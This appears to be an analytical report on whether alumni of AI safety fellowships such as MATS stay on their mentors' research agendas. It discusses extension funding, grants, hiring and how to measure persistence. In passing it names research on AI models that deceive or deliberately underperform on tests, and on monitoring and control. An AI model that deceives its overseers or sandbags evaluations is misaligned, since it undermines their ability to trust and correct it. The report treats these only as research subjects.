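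| Nina Panickssery | Hubinger | Activation steering | Alignment research at Anthropic | Unclear | Yes |
| Joseph Bloom | Nanda | Interpretability | Model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | Yes |
| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth | Alignment theory | Forecasting | No | No |
| Ryan Kidd | Wentworth | Alignment theory | Running MATS | No | No |

None of Hubinger's four alumni is clearly still working on the fellowship's agenda, although two work at the same company as he does. Treutlein at first stayed with his fellowship topic, publishing a follow-up on how to reward predictors for honesty when their predictions affect the outcome. He has since moved closer to Hubinger's current work on model organisms, which Hubinger described in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). In his October 2024 talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*,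 Hubinger mentioned a "Johannes" on his team, which fits Treutlein's profile. If this is Treutlein, the two are working together again.

Hobbhahn is harder to classify than the table suggests. He now runs Apollo Research, whose work includes testing AI models for deception, so he has left the subject of his fellowship papers. But Hubinger's stream at the time was on deceptive AI, so someone who compared Hobbhahn's current work with the stream's title instead of with those papers might well say he had returned to his mentor's agenda.

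MATS lists Hubinger as Panickssery's mentor, but Turner lists her fellowship paper, on steering Meta's Llama 2, among the outputs of his own stream, Team Shard. She is also an Anthropic co-author on Shilov and colleagues' paper, which continues gradient routing, an agenda that began in Turner's stream. This looks like a switch if Hubinger is her only mentor, but if Turner also counts as one, she has moved from one of his agendas to another. Either way, she has stayed in the same area, since both lines of work involve intervening on a model's internals.

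Nanda's stream could provide much better data than the others because it is so large. MATS's *Neel Nanda* gives the number of fellows he has worked with as about 60. He has also announced a change of direction. Since around mid-2024, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability, the hope of understanding a network thoroughly, and more optimistic about using partial understanding to help with practical safety problems, such as monitoring. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead. Fellows from before and after mid-2024 trained on somewhat different agendas, so any count should treat them separately.

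Bloom, the only one of the 60 who appears on MATS's front page, was a fellow in the winter of 2023–24, just before the change. He wrote SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, and later mentored a LASR Labs paper on a flaw in them. He now heads a team that works on transparency and model monitoring and recently published on detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. This sounds closer to Nanda's current work than to his work during Bloom's fellowship. Bloom may have followed his former mentor, or both may have responded to the same results, as many others in interpretability did.

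Wentworth's two known alumni have both left alignment research, at least for now. His field, agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason), has also shrunk at MIRI. In the comment about Thiergart, Kidd wrote that he would have been excited to see five researchers, whom he names, continue their experimental work on agent foundations there. At least one of them, Peter Barnett, is a MATS alumnus, and he moved to technical governance. Kidd doesn't say who mentored the five, so they don't belong in the count, but their case illustrates that alumni can only stay on an agenda at an organization that still supports it.

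Team Shard's four bring the total to 11 mentor-alumnus pairs. Two alumni stayed on their mentor's agenda, six left it, and three are unclear, so the share who stayed is between 18% and 45%. At least four of the 11 stayed in their mentor's area.

These percentages are probably too low for alumni in general. MATS profiles people with notable careers on its front page, and three of the six profiled alumni in the table have led new organizations. People usually found organizations to pursue ideas that existing ones neglect. An alumnus who has spent three years as the fourth member of the mentor's team is much less likely to be profiled. MATS's description of its shared Anthropic stream doesn't help identify such people either, since model organisms are only one of the stream's several research areas. MATS also writes that its fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, but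 it doesn't say what they work on there.

### What alumni wrote in 2024

The free-text answers to the 2024 survey come from a wider group. MATS published six of them as representative descriptions of what alumni were doing. Two respondents, both graduate students, were continuing their MATS research. One was in the first year of a program at Oxford, and the other was the student at Imperial who was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. A third, the postdoc, had moved to topics outside alignment. The remaining three were doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, working on agent foundations at MIRI, and co-founding a safety company. Any of this work could continue the person's fellowship research or depart from it.

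The answers about career plans are similar. The alumnus who joined Hubinger's team to work on model organisms was pausing a PhD to do so. Another intended to work out how to decompose neural networks into parts, as a first step in a long plan to solve alignment. A third planned to pursue about ten project ideas independently, starting with the quick ones. Others planned to work on policy. Several alumni had started organizations to pursue particular research agendas, but MATS didn't record whether those agendas were their mentors'.

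One respondent had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. This probably suggests shared interests, but the two could still have been pursuing different agendas.

MATS selected these answers from 72 responses, so two out of six is not an estimate of the rate among all alumni. The answers also can't simply be added to the 11 pairs, because some of the respondents are probably in those pairs too. They do show that the paths early alumni took included continuing a project, joining a mentor's team and dropping alignment altogether.

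MATS also noted that many of those who planned to continue with research were interested in mechanistic interpretability. If an area is popular enough, many alumni will end up in their mentor's area whether or not they are attached to it.

### How many would stay by chance

Comparing this effect with a chance baseline shows how large it is. If alumni were assigned to areas at random, with each area keeping its size, some would still land in their old mentor's area.

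On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave approximate shares for the program then under way. They add up to 102%, presumably because of rounding, so they need rescaling.

| Area | Kidd's figure | Rescaled share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 27% | 26.5% | 0.070 |
| Interpretability | 26% | 25.5% | 0.065 |
| Oversight and control | 18% | 17.6% | 0.031 |
| Agency | 12% | 11.8% | 0.014 |
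| Governance | 10% | 9.8% | 0.010 |
| Security | 9% | 8.8% | 0.008 |
| Total | 102% | 100% | 0.20 |

An alumnus has a 26.5% chance of having trained in evaluations and, after the random assignment, a 26.5% chance of working in evaluations. The chance of both is 0.265 × 0.265, or about 0.07. Adding up the same product for all six areas gives the chance that an alumnus ends up in their mentor's area:

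chance baseline = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₆² ≈ 0.20

where each *p* is the share of one area. About a fifth of alumni would therefore be in their mentor's area even if the mentor had made no difference and the fellow's own interests hadn't either.

To see what this does to an observed rate, suppose that someone traced a cohort and found 60% of alumni in their mentor's area. (The 60% is invented.) The part of the distance between chance and full persistence that this rate covers is:

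(0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

The result would also be 0.60 if half the alumni always stayed in the area and the other half were assigned to areas at random, because a fifth of the second half would end up in the same area by chance (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.60). Cohen's kappa uses the same correction to measure how much two people agree beyond chance.

The baseline of 0.20 is approximate. Kidd was asked how many mentors were in each category, so the figures may be shares of mentors, which will differ from shares of fellows if interpretability mentors take more fellows than governance mentors do. The calculation also assumes that each area is the same size when the alumni are counted as when they trained. If the sizes changed, each squared share should be replaced by the area's share at training multiplied by its later share. This might not change the baseline much. It would still be 0.20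 if evaluations grew to 40% of alumni, interpretability and oversight shrank to 15% each, agency fell to 5%, and governance and security rose to 15% and 10%.

The chance baseline is higher in a cohort dominated by one area. In winter 2023–24, interpretability featured in 52% of the closing presentations. If that was also its share of fellows, and the rest were spread evenly over the other five areas, the baseline would be about 0.32, and a less even spread would raise it. The same observed rate of 60% would then be only 41% of the way from chance to full persistence. Comparing raw rates would make the two cohorts look equally attached to their mentors' areas when they weren't.

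The baseline also differs between mentors in the same cohort. About 25% of an interpretability mentor's alumni would end up in interpretability by chance, but only 9% of a security mentor's alumni would end up in security. So Bloom's staying in interpretability is weaker evidence of attachment than a similar career in security would be.

The calculation so far covers only alumni still working in one of the six areas. If a fifth of a cohort had left the field, random assignment of the others would leave 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, of all alumni in their mentor's area. The baseline is therefore 16% for an observed rate that counts all alumni, and 20% for one that counts only those still in the six areas.

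Chance matters much less when persistence is measured by agenda rather than by area. If each of the six areas contained five agendas of equal size, the baseline would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. Gradient routing is much smaller than one of those hypothetical agendas, so two fellows from one four-person team are very unlikely to both end up on a gradient routing paper by accident. Cases like these are more informative than those of alumni who only stayed in the same area. But they don't show that the mentor was the cause, because fellows who apply to a stream already tend to like its agenda.

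### How to make a proper count

A proper count would start with every fellow in a cohort, taken from the program's own records, including those who dropped out or never published. For each fellow-mentor pair, someone would write a short description of the mentor's agenda during the program. They should do this before looking at the fellow's later work, because a description like "model internals" is easy to stretch once they can see that stretching it would produce a match.

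The next step would be to collect each alumnus's papers and public job descriptions from a fixed period, such as the third year after the program. Two readers who know the field but not who mentored whom would then assign each paper to an agenda. Removing names and references would help, because the abstract of Shilov and colleagues cites Cloud's earlier paper, and many readers would recognize the stream from that. The readers' rate of agreement should be published with the results. If they often disagree, as they probably would, the persistence rate is at least that uncertain. They should also record whether an alumnus led a paper or was one of several contributors, which matters for Goldman-Wetzler.

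Text similarity could serve as a check on the readers. Software can turn each abstract into a list of numbers so that abstracts on related subjects get similar lists. For each alumnus, a researcher would rank all the mentors in the cohort by how similar their abstracts from the time of the program are to the alumnus's later ones, leaving out papers the two wrote together. A recent MATS cohort has about 100 mentors, so with no persistence, an alumnus's own mentor would come first about 1% of the time and rank around 50th on average. Repeating the ranking with only mentors in the same area would show whether alumni are close to their own mentor's agenda or only to the area.

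Similar wording can be misleading, though. Many papers about removing knowledge from models use the same vocabulary whatever their method, and an alumnus who tries to refute the mentor's agenda will write abstracts much like the mentor's. The readers' judgment should therefore come first.

Papers also take time to appear, and some alumni never write any. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, 10 of the 12 respondents to the 2025 alumni survey whose latest cohort was 6.1 reported a publication since the program, compared with 6 of the 15 from cohort 8.0, many of whom had only just finished. Alumni in security or government may publish nothing that reveals their topic. A researcher should report these people as unknown and give bounds on the persistence rate, because counting them as having left their mentor's agenda would make persistence look lower in the jobs where people publish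 least.

Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind. The closest work is another part of the same unsigned analysis, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, which links the applications of fellows in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 to their later publications, for about 50 to 80 people per cohort. It was meant to find out which applicants go on to publish, and none of the analyses it lists sorts the papers by agenda. It has already matched alumni of those cohorts to their papers, but someone would still have to read the papers and compare each one with the stream its author came from to get a first estimate.

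## How extension funding prolongs work with the mentor

Anyone sorting those papers by agenda would have to account for the extension, because some will come from projects that fellows began in the main program and finished on extension funding.

### Who gets an extension and who pays for it

In spring 2024, fellows who wanted an extension needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and money from outside MATS. The money generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to people and projects in AI safety, or from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving. MATS alumni and contractors graded the plans. Fifty fellows applied, and MATS admitted 36 of them for a four-month extension.

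The mentor's opinion probably counted for more than the other requirements. In an older set of answers for applicants, MATS said that its executives, and likely the funders, would ask for the mentor's endorsement and "usually defer to their judgment". A fellow whose mentor didn't want the project to continue therefore had little chance of an extension, even with a good plan.

For its 2025 program, MATS still asked fellows to have an endorsement and outside funding for a four-month extension. It now arranges the funding itself and offers extensions of six or twelve months. MATS says decisions depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of what fellows submitted during the main program. Endorsed fellows no longer have to persuade an outside funder that the agenda deserves money, which should help those working on agendas that funders find less attractive.

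| | Spring 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 or 12 months |
| Basis for admission | Mentor's endorsement, outside funding, graded research plan | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of work from the main program |
| Source of funding | Usually the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy | MATS arranges it |
| Share of applicants admitted | 72% | About 80% |

In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS lists an extension stipend of $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. A six-month extension therefore costs about $94,000 per fellow, not counting offices and staff.

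According to the same call, over 80% of fellows receive an extension, but MATS wrote in January 2026 that about 75% continue into one. The higher figure may be the share of extension applicants whom MATS accepts. If MATS accepts 80% of applicants and 75% of all fellows continue, about 94% must apply, which is plausible. At that acceptance rate, 80% of all fellows could continue only if all of them applied and nobody turned down an offer. The 75% figure is also close to the 75 out of 98 that MATS reported in 2025.

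MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. This is consistent with its other figures. All fellows spend 12 weeks in the main program, and if three quarters of them stay for a 26-week extension, that adds an average of 19.5 extension weeks per fellow, or 62% of the total time. If every extension lasted a year, the share would be 76%.

In 2024, mentors usually stayed involved during the extension but met fellows less often, and alumni advised later fellows to plan for a mentor's absence. Research managers made up for some of this. Fellows found them more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors were less engaged and fellows had to work more independently.

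### What the spring 2024 fellows did next

The most detailed account of an extension is MATS's retrospective on the one that ran from April to July 2024. Sixteen of the 36 fellows, most of them based at the London office, answered a survey near the end. Eighteen took part in a follow-up survey and interviews, with data dated to early December, a little over four months after the extension ended. MATS gives this interval as five months in one place and three in another.

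Almost all of the fellows extended because they were excited about their research. They felt that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. All worked full-time on the extension and none dropped out. They were evenly divided on whether their output fell below, met or exceeded their initial goals.

About 75% of the fellows published a paper, a blog post or code. According to the retrospective's summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all fellows. But according to the body, about 57% of all fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. Out of 36 fellows, that is about 15 people by the summary's figure and about 21 by the body's.

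The career outcomes are also easier to judge as numbers of people, since each respondent to the follow-up is worth almost six percentage points.

| Position in December 2024 | Share of respondents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| Doctoral study | 22% | 4 |
| Established organization | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |
| Co-founded an organization | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
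| No employment | 17% | 3 |

The summary gives 6% at technical safety organizations, while the body gives about 17% at established organizations. Both could be right if two of the three people at established organizations worked for ones that don't do technical safety research. The table adds up to exactly 18 with three people in that row, so 17% is probably correct for established organizations of all kinds.

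MATS also sorted the same 18 people by how much safety work they did. Eleven worked on AI safety full-time, four did some safety-related work and three did none. The three who did none could be the people without employment. MATS would then have counted the person building skills outside AI safety among the four doing some safety-related work, which seems a generous classification.

MATS didn't report whether anyone was still on the mentor's agenda. The six independent researchers and four doctoral students had more freedom than most employees to continue an existing project, so they were probably the most likely to have stayed on it. But several respondents said they were in transition or doing independent research while they looked for a permanent job. Some of the independent researchers may have kept to the mentor's agenda only until an employer gave them other work.

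### Plans were a poor guide to outcomes

In the survey near the end of the extension, about seven of the 16 respondents named a job at an existing safety organization as their first choice, and nine named it as their second. MATS included technical jobs in capabilities and general engineering in this category. Its summary instead says that most fellows aimed to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), but the main text calls this a common first choice without giving a number.

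MATS found four people who clearly did what they had planned, among those whose plans and outcomes it could compare. Two entered or continued a PhD, one co-founded an organization and one joined a safety organization. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and did so. Several had tried and failed, and one person had taken a technical job at such a company, though not on safety. At least one person who had aimed for a frontier lab was unemployed.

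A survey asking fellows whether they intended to stay on their mentor's agenda would therefore poorly predict whether they did. Many of these fellows knew what job they wanted but couldn't get it, and would presumably have accepted a job on a different agenda if one had come up.

At least 60% of them were also uncertain about their career direction, a category in which MATS includes uncertainty about which research agendas are most promising. The median respondent rated their certainty about their career plans at 6.5 out of 10. Between 30% and 50% questioned whether research suited them, and a smaller number wondered whether safety organizations would let them choose their own research direction, or whether alignment is solvable. They had these doubts after six months or more on a research project, in most cases presumably on their mentor's agenda, which suggests that fellows can work on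 an agenda for that long without settling on it.

### What the extension does to persistence

At first, the extension raises persistence by paying fellows to finish their projects. According to MATS, fellows in the Anthropic stream, for example, often receive funding and continued mentorship to complete their project, usually as first or joint first author of a paper. After a ten-week main program, a six-month extension can bring a fellow's time on a project to about 36 weeks. Everyone who does this counts as staying on the project, and usually on the agenda, but only in the sense that they are still in the program.

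The extra months could have a lasting effect too. A fellow who publishes on gradient routing becomes known for it, and people who want to hire or collaborate on that subject will find them more easily. The fellow also has code, skills and follow-up questions that would be less useful on another agenda. But finishing a paper can also make it easier to leave, because someone who would have felt bad about abandoning a half-finished project can move on once it is published. The 2024 retrospective can't show which effect is larger, because MATS compared the fellows' careers with their plans, not with the careers of similar fellows who had no extension.

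Comparing alumni who had an extension with those who didn't would be misleading, because mentors help decide who gets one. Suppose that 50 out of 100 fellows will be on their mentor's agenda in two years whatever happens. Mentors can partly tell who they are, and endorse 75 fellows, including 45 of the 50. If those 75 get extensions and the extensions have no effect, 60% of the extended fellows will still be on the agenda, compared with 20% of the others.

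| Invented cohort | Fellows | On the mentor's agenda after two years | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an extension | 75 | 45 | 60% |
| Without an extension | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Fellows with an extension are three times as likely to stay on their mentor's agenda, although in this example the extension made no difference to anyone. In practice, the gap could be smaller, since mentors don't endorse fellows only for sharing their interests. A mentor may endorse an excellent researcher who plans to move to another agenda, or decline to endorse one who is devoted to the mentor's agenda but had weak results. Some fellows also skip the extension because they already have a job, possibly on the mentor's team.

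A better comparison would be between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. If reviewers score the research plans, these two groups should be otherwise similar, so a large difference in their later agendas would probably be due to the extension. But MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants, so each cohort has few rejected fellows, and those rejected because they lacked an endorsement would have to be excluded. A useful study would need to pool several cohorts.

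The extension also makes it easier for fellows to leave the agenda, because they have more independence and can work with people from other streams. Sara Price, a fellow in the 2024 extension, thought it was the most valuable part of MATS because it gave her "more time to explore independently" and to collaborate more broadly. In London, fellows and visiting organizations gave weekly talks, and the cohort visited Google DeepMind.

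Many fellows had much less contact of this kind. In 2024, 16 of the 36 were in London, four were in Berkeley and 16 worked remotely. Of those who signed up for the London office, 58% came regularly, 25% came less often and 17% hardly came at all. Some fellows felt more isolated than they had in the main program. Most appreciated the extension as a time to carry out a plan, with fewer events and commitments than in the more exploratory main program. Few fellows therefore seem likely to change agendas during the extension, and the contacts they make probably matter more when they look for their next position.

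### One fellow's extension in 2026

Boyd Kane's time on Team Shard, from January to March 2026, fits this pattern. The stream spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments before settling on projects, whereas Kane's impression is that most streams spend two weeks or less. That left about seven weeks for the project, and a six-month extension would be almost four times as long.

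Kane spent the first part of the extension at home in Cape Town, where he and his co-author prepared a submission to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. He then planned to move to London, get stronger results for the paper and look for a job. He said he wanted whichever job would do most to reduce global catastrophic risks from AI. It could be on Turner's or Cloud's agenda, but he didn't make that a condition.

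He advises newcomers not to look for work during the main program. He estimates that applications and interview preparation would take at least a day a week, and he thinks a good reference from the mentor is worth more than the time saved by starting early. If other fellows think the same way, they have a strong reason to concentrate on the mentor's project until they have the reference, whatever they hope to work on later.

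Kane thinks the extension is the right time to look for a job, and that MATS is happy for fellows to end it early if they find one. He suspects the extension is partly meant to keep fellows who need to pay rent from taking the first well-paid capabilities job they are offered. If he is right, the extension improves retention even if it doesn't improve persistence, because a fellow with six months' income can wait for a safety job on any agenda.

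Kane guesses that about 60% of his cohort went to London for the extension and that 10% to 15% received job offers during the program or shortly afterward, but he stresses that both figures are rough. If the second is about right, the great majority of fellows began their extension without a job offer, and a survey at that point would have recorded almost none of their eventual choices.

### Surveys taken during an extension

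The size of this error depends on how long extensions last. Suppose 75 of 100 fellows get an extension, and all 75 work on their mentor's agenda until the extension ends. Thirty of them then stay on the agenda and 45 leave. Of the 25 without an extension, five stay on the agenda throughout. Persistence is 80% during the extension and 35% afterward.

| Months since the main program | 4-month extension | 6-month extension | 12-month extension |
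|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 35% | 35% | 80% |
| 15 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

These counts are invented, but MATS has lengthened its extensions from four months to six or twelve. In the example, extending funding from four months to six raises persistence at the five-month mark from 35% to 80%, although no alumnus makes a different choice once funding ends. Someone comparing the 2024 and 2026 cohorts at five months could easily mistake this for a large increase in mentors' influence.

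Leaving out everyone still on an extension also biases the estimate. At five months, with six-month extensions, only the 25 fellows who never had one would remain, and persistence among them is 20%. That figure is too low because the group includes the people whom mentors chose not to endorse. In practice, it would also include fellows who ended an extension early to take a job, and their persistence could be higher or lower than average.

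The best approach is to measure each alumnus a fixed time after their program funding ends, such as two years. Until that time has passed, researchers can report fellows on extensions as a separate group. Doing so would also matter for the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, where at least 15 of the 123 respondents came from cohort 8.0, which had only recently finished. If they took extensions at the usual rate, about 11 of them still had one to complete.

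Counting from the end of funding would also make programs easier to compare, because they differ in how much of the funded period they call an extension. The Anthropic Fellows program lasts four months "with possible extension", according to Anthropic. The Astra cohort that began in January 2026 had a three-month program followed by a separate three-month extension, according to Constellation. For the next cohort, Constellation describes a single program from September 2026 to February 2027. Three months after the main program, a fellow from the January cohort could have been just finishing the extension, while one from the September cohort will have gone three months without program funding.

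### Continuing on an independent grant

When the extension ends, alumni without a job or a place in a degree program can continue only if someone else pays them. Six of the 18 respondents were doing independent research in December 2024, more than were in any other position. Grants are especially important for agendas that few organizations hire for, such as agent foundations.

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main sources of such grants, has closed. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) explains that the fund's managers decided to step back, partly because they had other work they considered more valuable. The fund's lead also found that some of the grants that excited him most, including grants to individuals, created legal difficulties and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that hosts EA Funds. He added that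 the closure leaves less of a gap than it would have a few years ago, because other funders now run large programs for technical AI safety and career changes.

EA Funds has started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications from individuals at any time. Lundin (2026) says in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that the old fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, or five and a half months of the current MATS extension stipend. The new fund begins with a seed grant of roughly $1 million, which would pay that stipend to about 11 people for a year if spent on nothing else.

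Lundin's main concern is the shortage of organizations. He argues that the field has many ways to develop people, such as fellowships and grants for learning new skills, but far fewer ways to start the organizations that could employ them. An alumnus who wants another year on the mentor's agenda is eligible, but one who wants to turn the agenda into a new organization seems closer to what the fund is looking for.

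About three quarters of the old fund's remaining money, or $2.8 million, is for existing applicants and other projects of the kind it used to support. Much of this will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share evaluations and split the cost of grants. EA Funds expects the platform's first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, far more than the seed grant. Alumni can apply as individuals, but they will compete with organizations of every kind.

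MATS now offers another way to continue. In August 2026, it opened applications for a Residency of six to 24 months for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year. One track is open to groups including alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab, and another gives researchers a two-year staff position to develop an independent agenda. A third supports people founding new agendas or organizations, and MATS says it isn't for people who want to join or extend an existing agenda. With about 120 offers for a single cohort and three cohorts a year, the Residency could take at most about one in 12 alumni, even if nobody else applied.

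The Residency could support some alumni who stay on their mentor's agenda, particularly in the two-year position, but it prioritizes researchers with their own direction. Someone with one published paper from a fellowship may also lack the substantial body of work that MATS asks for.

Delays in funding could matter as much as the amount. Lundin warns that the new fund will respond slowly at first, and that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. According to thezvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the first round closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due around October 23 and a second round expected to finish in January 2027. A fellow from Kane's cohort on a six-month extension would run out of funding around October. If that fellow missed the August deadline, the next decision could be three months away, long enough that a job on another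 agenda might be the only affordable choice.

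## How first jobs keep alumni on an agenda or move them off it

Once program funding ends, most alumni need an employer, a doctoral supervisor or a co-founder, and that person usually has a say in what they work on next. A mentor who hires a former fellow can continue the research they began together, while a manager on another team, even at the same company, will be working on different questions.

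### Working for the mentor

Alumni are most likely to stay on a mentor's agenda if they go to work for the mentor. Aryan Bhatt went from Astra to Redwood Research, where his mentor Buck Shlegeris works, and now mentors Astra fellows. Michael Chen worked with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, during Astra. He told Constellation that he joined METR's policy team immediately afterward.

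Anthropic and Constellation both publish figures that might seem to show how common this is.

| Program | Figure | What it measures | Fellows covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 40% | Received a full-time offer | "Previous cohorts" | Call with a January 2026 deadline |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% | Joined Anthropic full-time | "Past cohorts" | Call with an October 2026 deadline |
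| Astra | Over 80% | Work full-time in AI safety, for any employer | First cohort | Calls for the January and September 2026 cohorts |

The lower Anthropic figure doesn't necessarily mean that the company has become less willing to hire fellows, because its earlier call counted offers, some of which fellows presumably declined. If both figures described the same people, about seven in eight of those with offers would have accepted. The later figure also covers more people, some of whom finished recently and may still join.

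The number of people behind these percentages has grown a lot. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and in a cohort of 15, "over 40%" would mean at least seven people. More than 200 have now taken part. If we guess that 150 of them had finished when Anthropic calculated the later figure, "over 35%" would mean at least 53.

Anthropic also looks for applicants who would be interested in working there full-time, so many fellows arrive hoping to join the company, whoever ends up mentoring them.

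Fellows who join their mentor's employer don't necessarily join their mentor's team. Anthropic doesn't break the 35% down by team or by the six areas its mentors work in, so the share of all fellows who joined their mentor's team could be from zero to a little over 35%.

If Anthropic spread its hires evenly over the six areas regardless of their training, one in six hires would end up in their mentor's area, or about 6% of all fellows. The actual share is probably well above that. A mentor has watched the fellow work for four months and often has a project for them to continue, so the mentor is probably more likely than other managers to hire them.

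Astra's 80% retention rate covers only the first cohort, and Constellation doesn't give that cohort's size or say how many of its members joined a mentor's organization. *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, Constellation's call for applicants to the September 2026 cohort, repeats the figure without adding any information about where fellows go.

Mentors also can't hire everyone they train. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said someone on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports, as an example of how flat these organizations are. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows. Even if he managed 18 people, all former fellows of his, the other 42 or so would have to work elsewhere. Some teams are growing fast (Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year), but they also hire people who never did a fellowship.

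### What a mentor's reference does

Alumni who look for work elsewhere depend heavily on their mentor's reference. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organizations need. Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a strong endorsement from someone they trusted, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

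MATS attributes this to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Employers therefore want people who need little help, and a former supervisor is well placed to tell them which candidates those are.

A reference is most useful when the employer knows how the referee rates other people. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant." An employer learns much more when a well-known safety researcher who has supervised 20 fellows calls one of them the best.

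Organizations suggested that every fellow should leave with a structured evaluation from the mentor, covering research taste (judgment about which questions are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. These qualities matter on almost any agenda, so a good evaluation can help an alumnus move off the mentor's agenda. For example, an interpretability mentor can tell an evaluations team that a fellow runs experiments quickly and needs little help, and the team can hire her for that, whatever the results of her interpretability project.

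Mentors tend to know more people who work on problems like their own, and those people can more easily judge what a fellow achieved. A mentor's reference therefore probably helps most with jobs in the same area. It may do more to keep alumni in that area than on the mentor's agenda.

The alumni surveys are inconclusive. According to the unsigned analysis of MATS data, 21 of the 123 respondents to the 2025 alumni survey (17%) said MATS had helped them through a reference from their mentor, while 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. The figure for references seems low for something employers weigh so heavily, but alumni often don't know what their mentor told an employer, and some may have counted a mentor's introduction as a professional connection. The analysis also doesn't show whether respondents' jobs were on their mentors'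 agendas.

Several organizations told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This gives mentors another advantage as employers, since they at least know how much help the fellow needed. If programs adopted structured evaluations, other employers would have some of this knowledge and could hire the fellow more easily. More alumni might then find jobs in AI safety, while fewer stayed on their mentor's agenda.

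### Iterators and connectors

MATS's surveys of employers are also relevant to how much choice alumni have over their next agenda. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which MATS published in May 2024, draws on 31 interviews from that winter and spring and divides the people safety teams need into three types. Iterators advance an existing agenda through experiments. Connectors start new agendas by turning theoretical arguments about AI risk into testable research. Amplifiers manage people and projects so that a team can grow.

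On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd named Nanda and Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez as iterators. His examples of connectors were Shlegeris, for AI control, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.

In 2024, MATS found that iterators were most wanted by the safety teams of large AI companies and by organizations with fewer than ten staff. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, then iterators. Connectors were listed only for independent research, where they ranked below iterators. Kidd later explained that hardly anyone hires connectors, because a person who is good at starting agendas is already well known and probably runs an organization.

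An employer who wants an iterator already has an agenda for that person to work on, so alumni who take such jobs can stay on their mentor's agenda only if someone is hiring for it. A low persistence rate among iterators may therefore reflect only a shortage of jobs. Suppose eight fellows finish a program on the same agenda, and organizations working on it have two vacancies. If two fellows fill them and the other six take iterator jobs on other agendas, persistence is 25%, even if all eight wanted to stay. Eight vacancies could raise it to 100%, even if none of the fellows cared much about the agenda.

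Iterators aren't completely free to move between agendas, though. Employers who want someone productive from the start have reason to prefer candidates who already know the methods, and methods differ more between areas than within them. Someone who has trained sparse autoencoders can probably move to another kind of interpretability faster than to security. Strong demand for iterators is therefore likely to reduce persistence by agenda more than persistence by area.

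Employers still strongly preferred iterators in late 2025, according to MATS. But most of the technical organizations it interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experimental work. Kidd cited the same trend in his podcast interview, but thought amplifiers would probably be most in demand within a year or two.

It isn't clear how either change would affect persistence. Connectors by definition start new agendas, so an employer who hires more of them will have more people leave their mentors' agendas. But an employer who lets researchers set their own direction also lets them continue the work they did as fellows, which an iterator's job may not allow.

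These forecasts warrant some caution. MATS describes its later report as a synthesis of interview impressions. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked. It had the impression that the three types still made sense, but that companies increasingly wanted people who combined the iterator and connector types, or iterators with exceptional research taste.

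### Jobs at frontier companies

The same interviews describe two kinds of safety work at frontier companies. Researchers test new ideas for making models safer, while implementation staff build the successful ones into products. Implementation is difficult because a change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly give implementation jobs to engineers they already employ. Alumni who come straight from a fellowship have a better chance of getting a research job, particularly if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

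A research job is closer to what alumni did as fellows, but the team usually chooses the topic. In its January 2026 call, Anthropic describes its staff as working on "just a few large-scale research efforts" and says it values this over smaller, more specific puzzles. This is standard text about the whole company, though, and its safety researchers cover a wide range of subjects. Researchers can also bring ideas with them, as Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler did with gradient routing, which they developed in Turner's stream and have continued to publish on at Anthropic.

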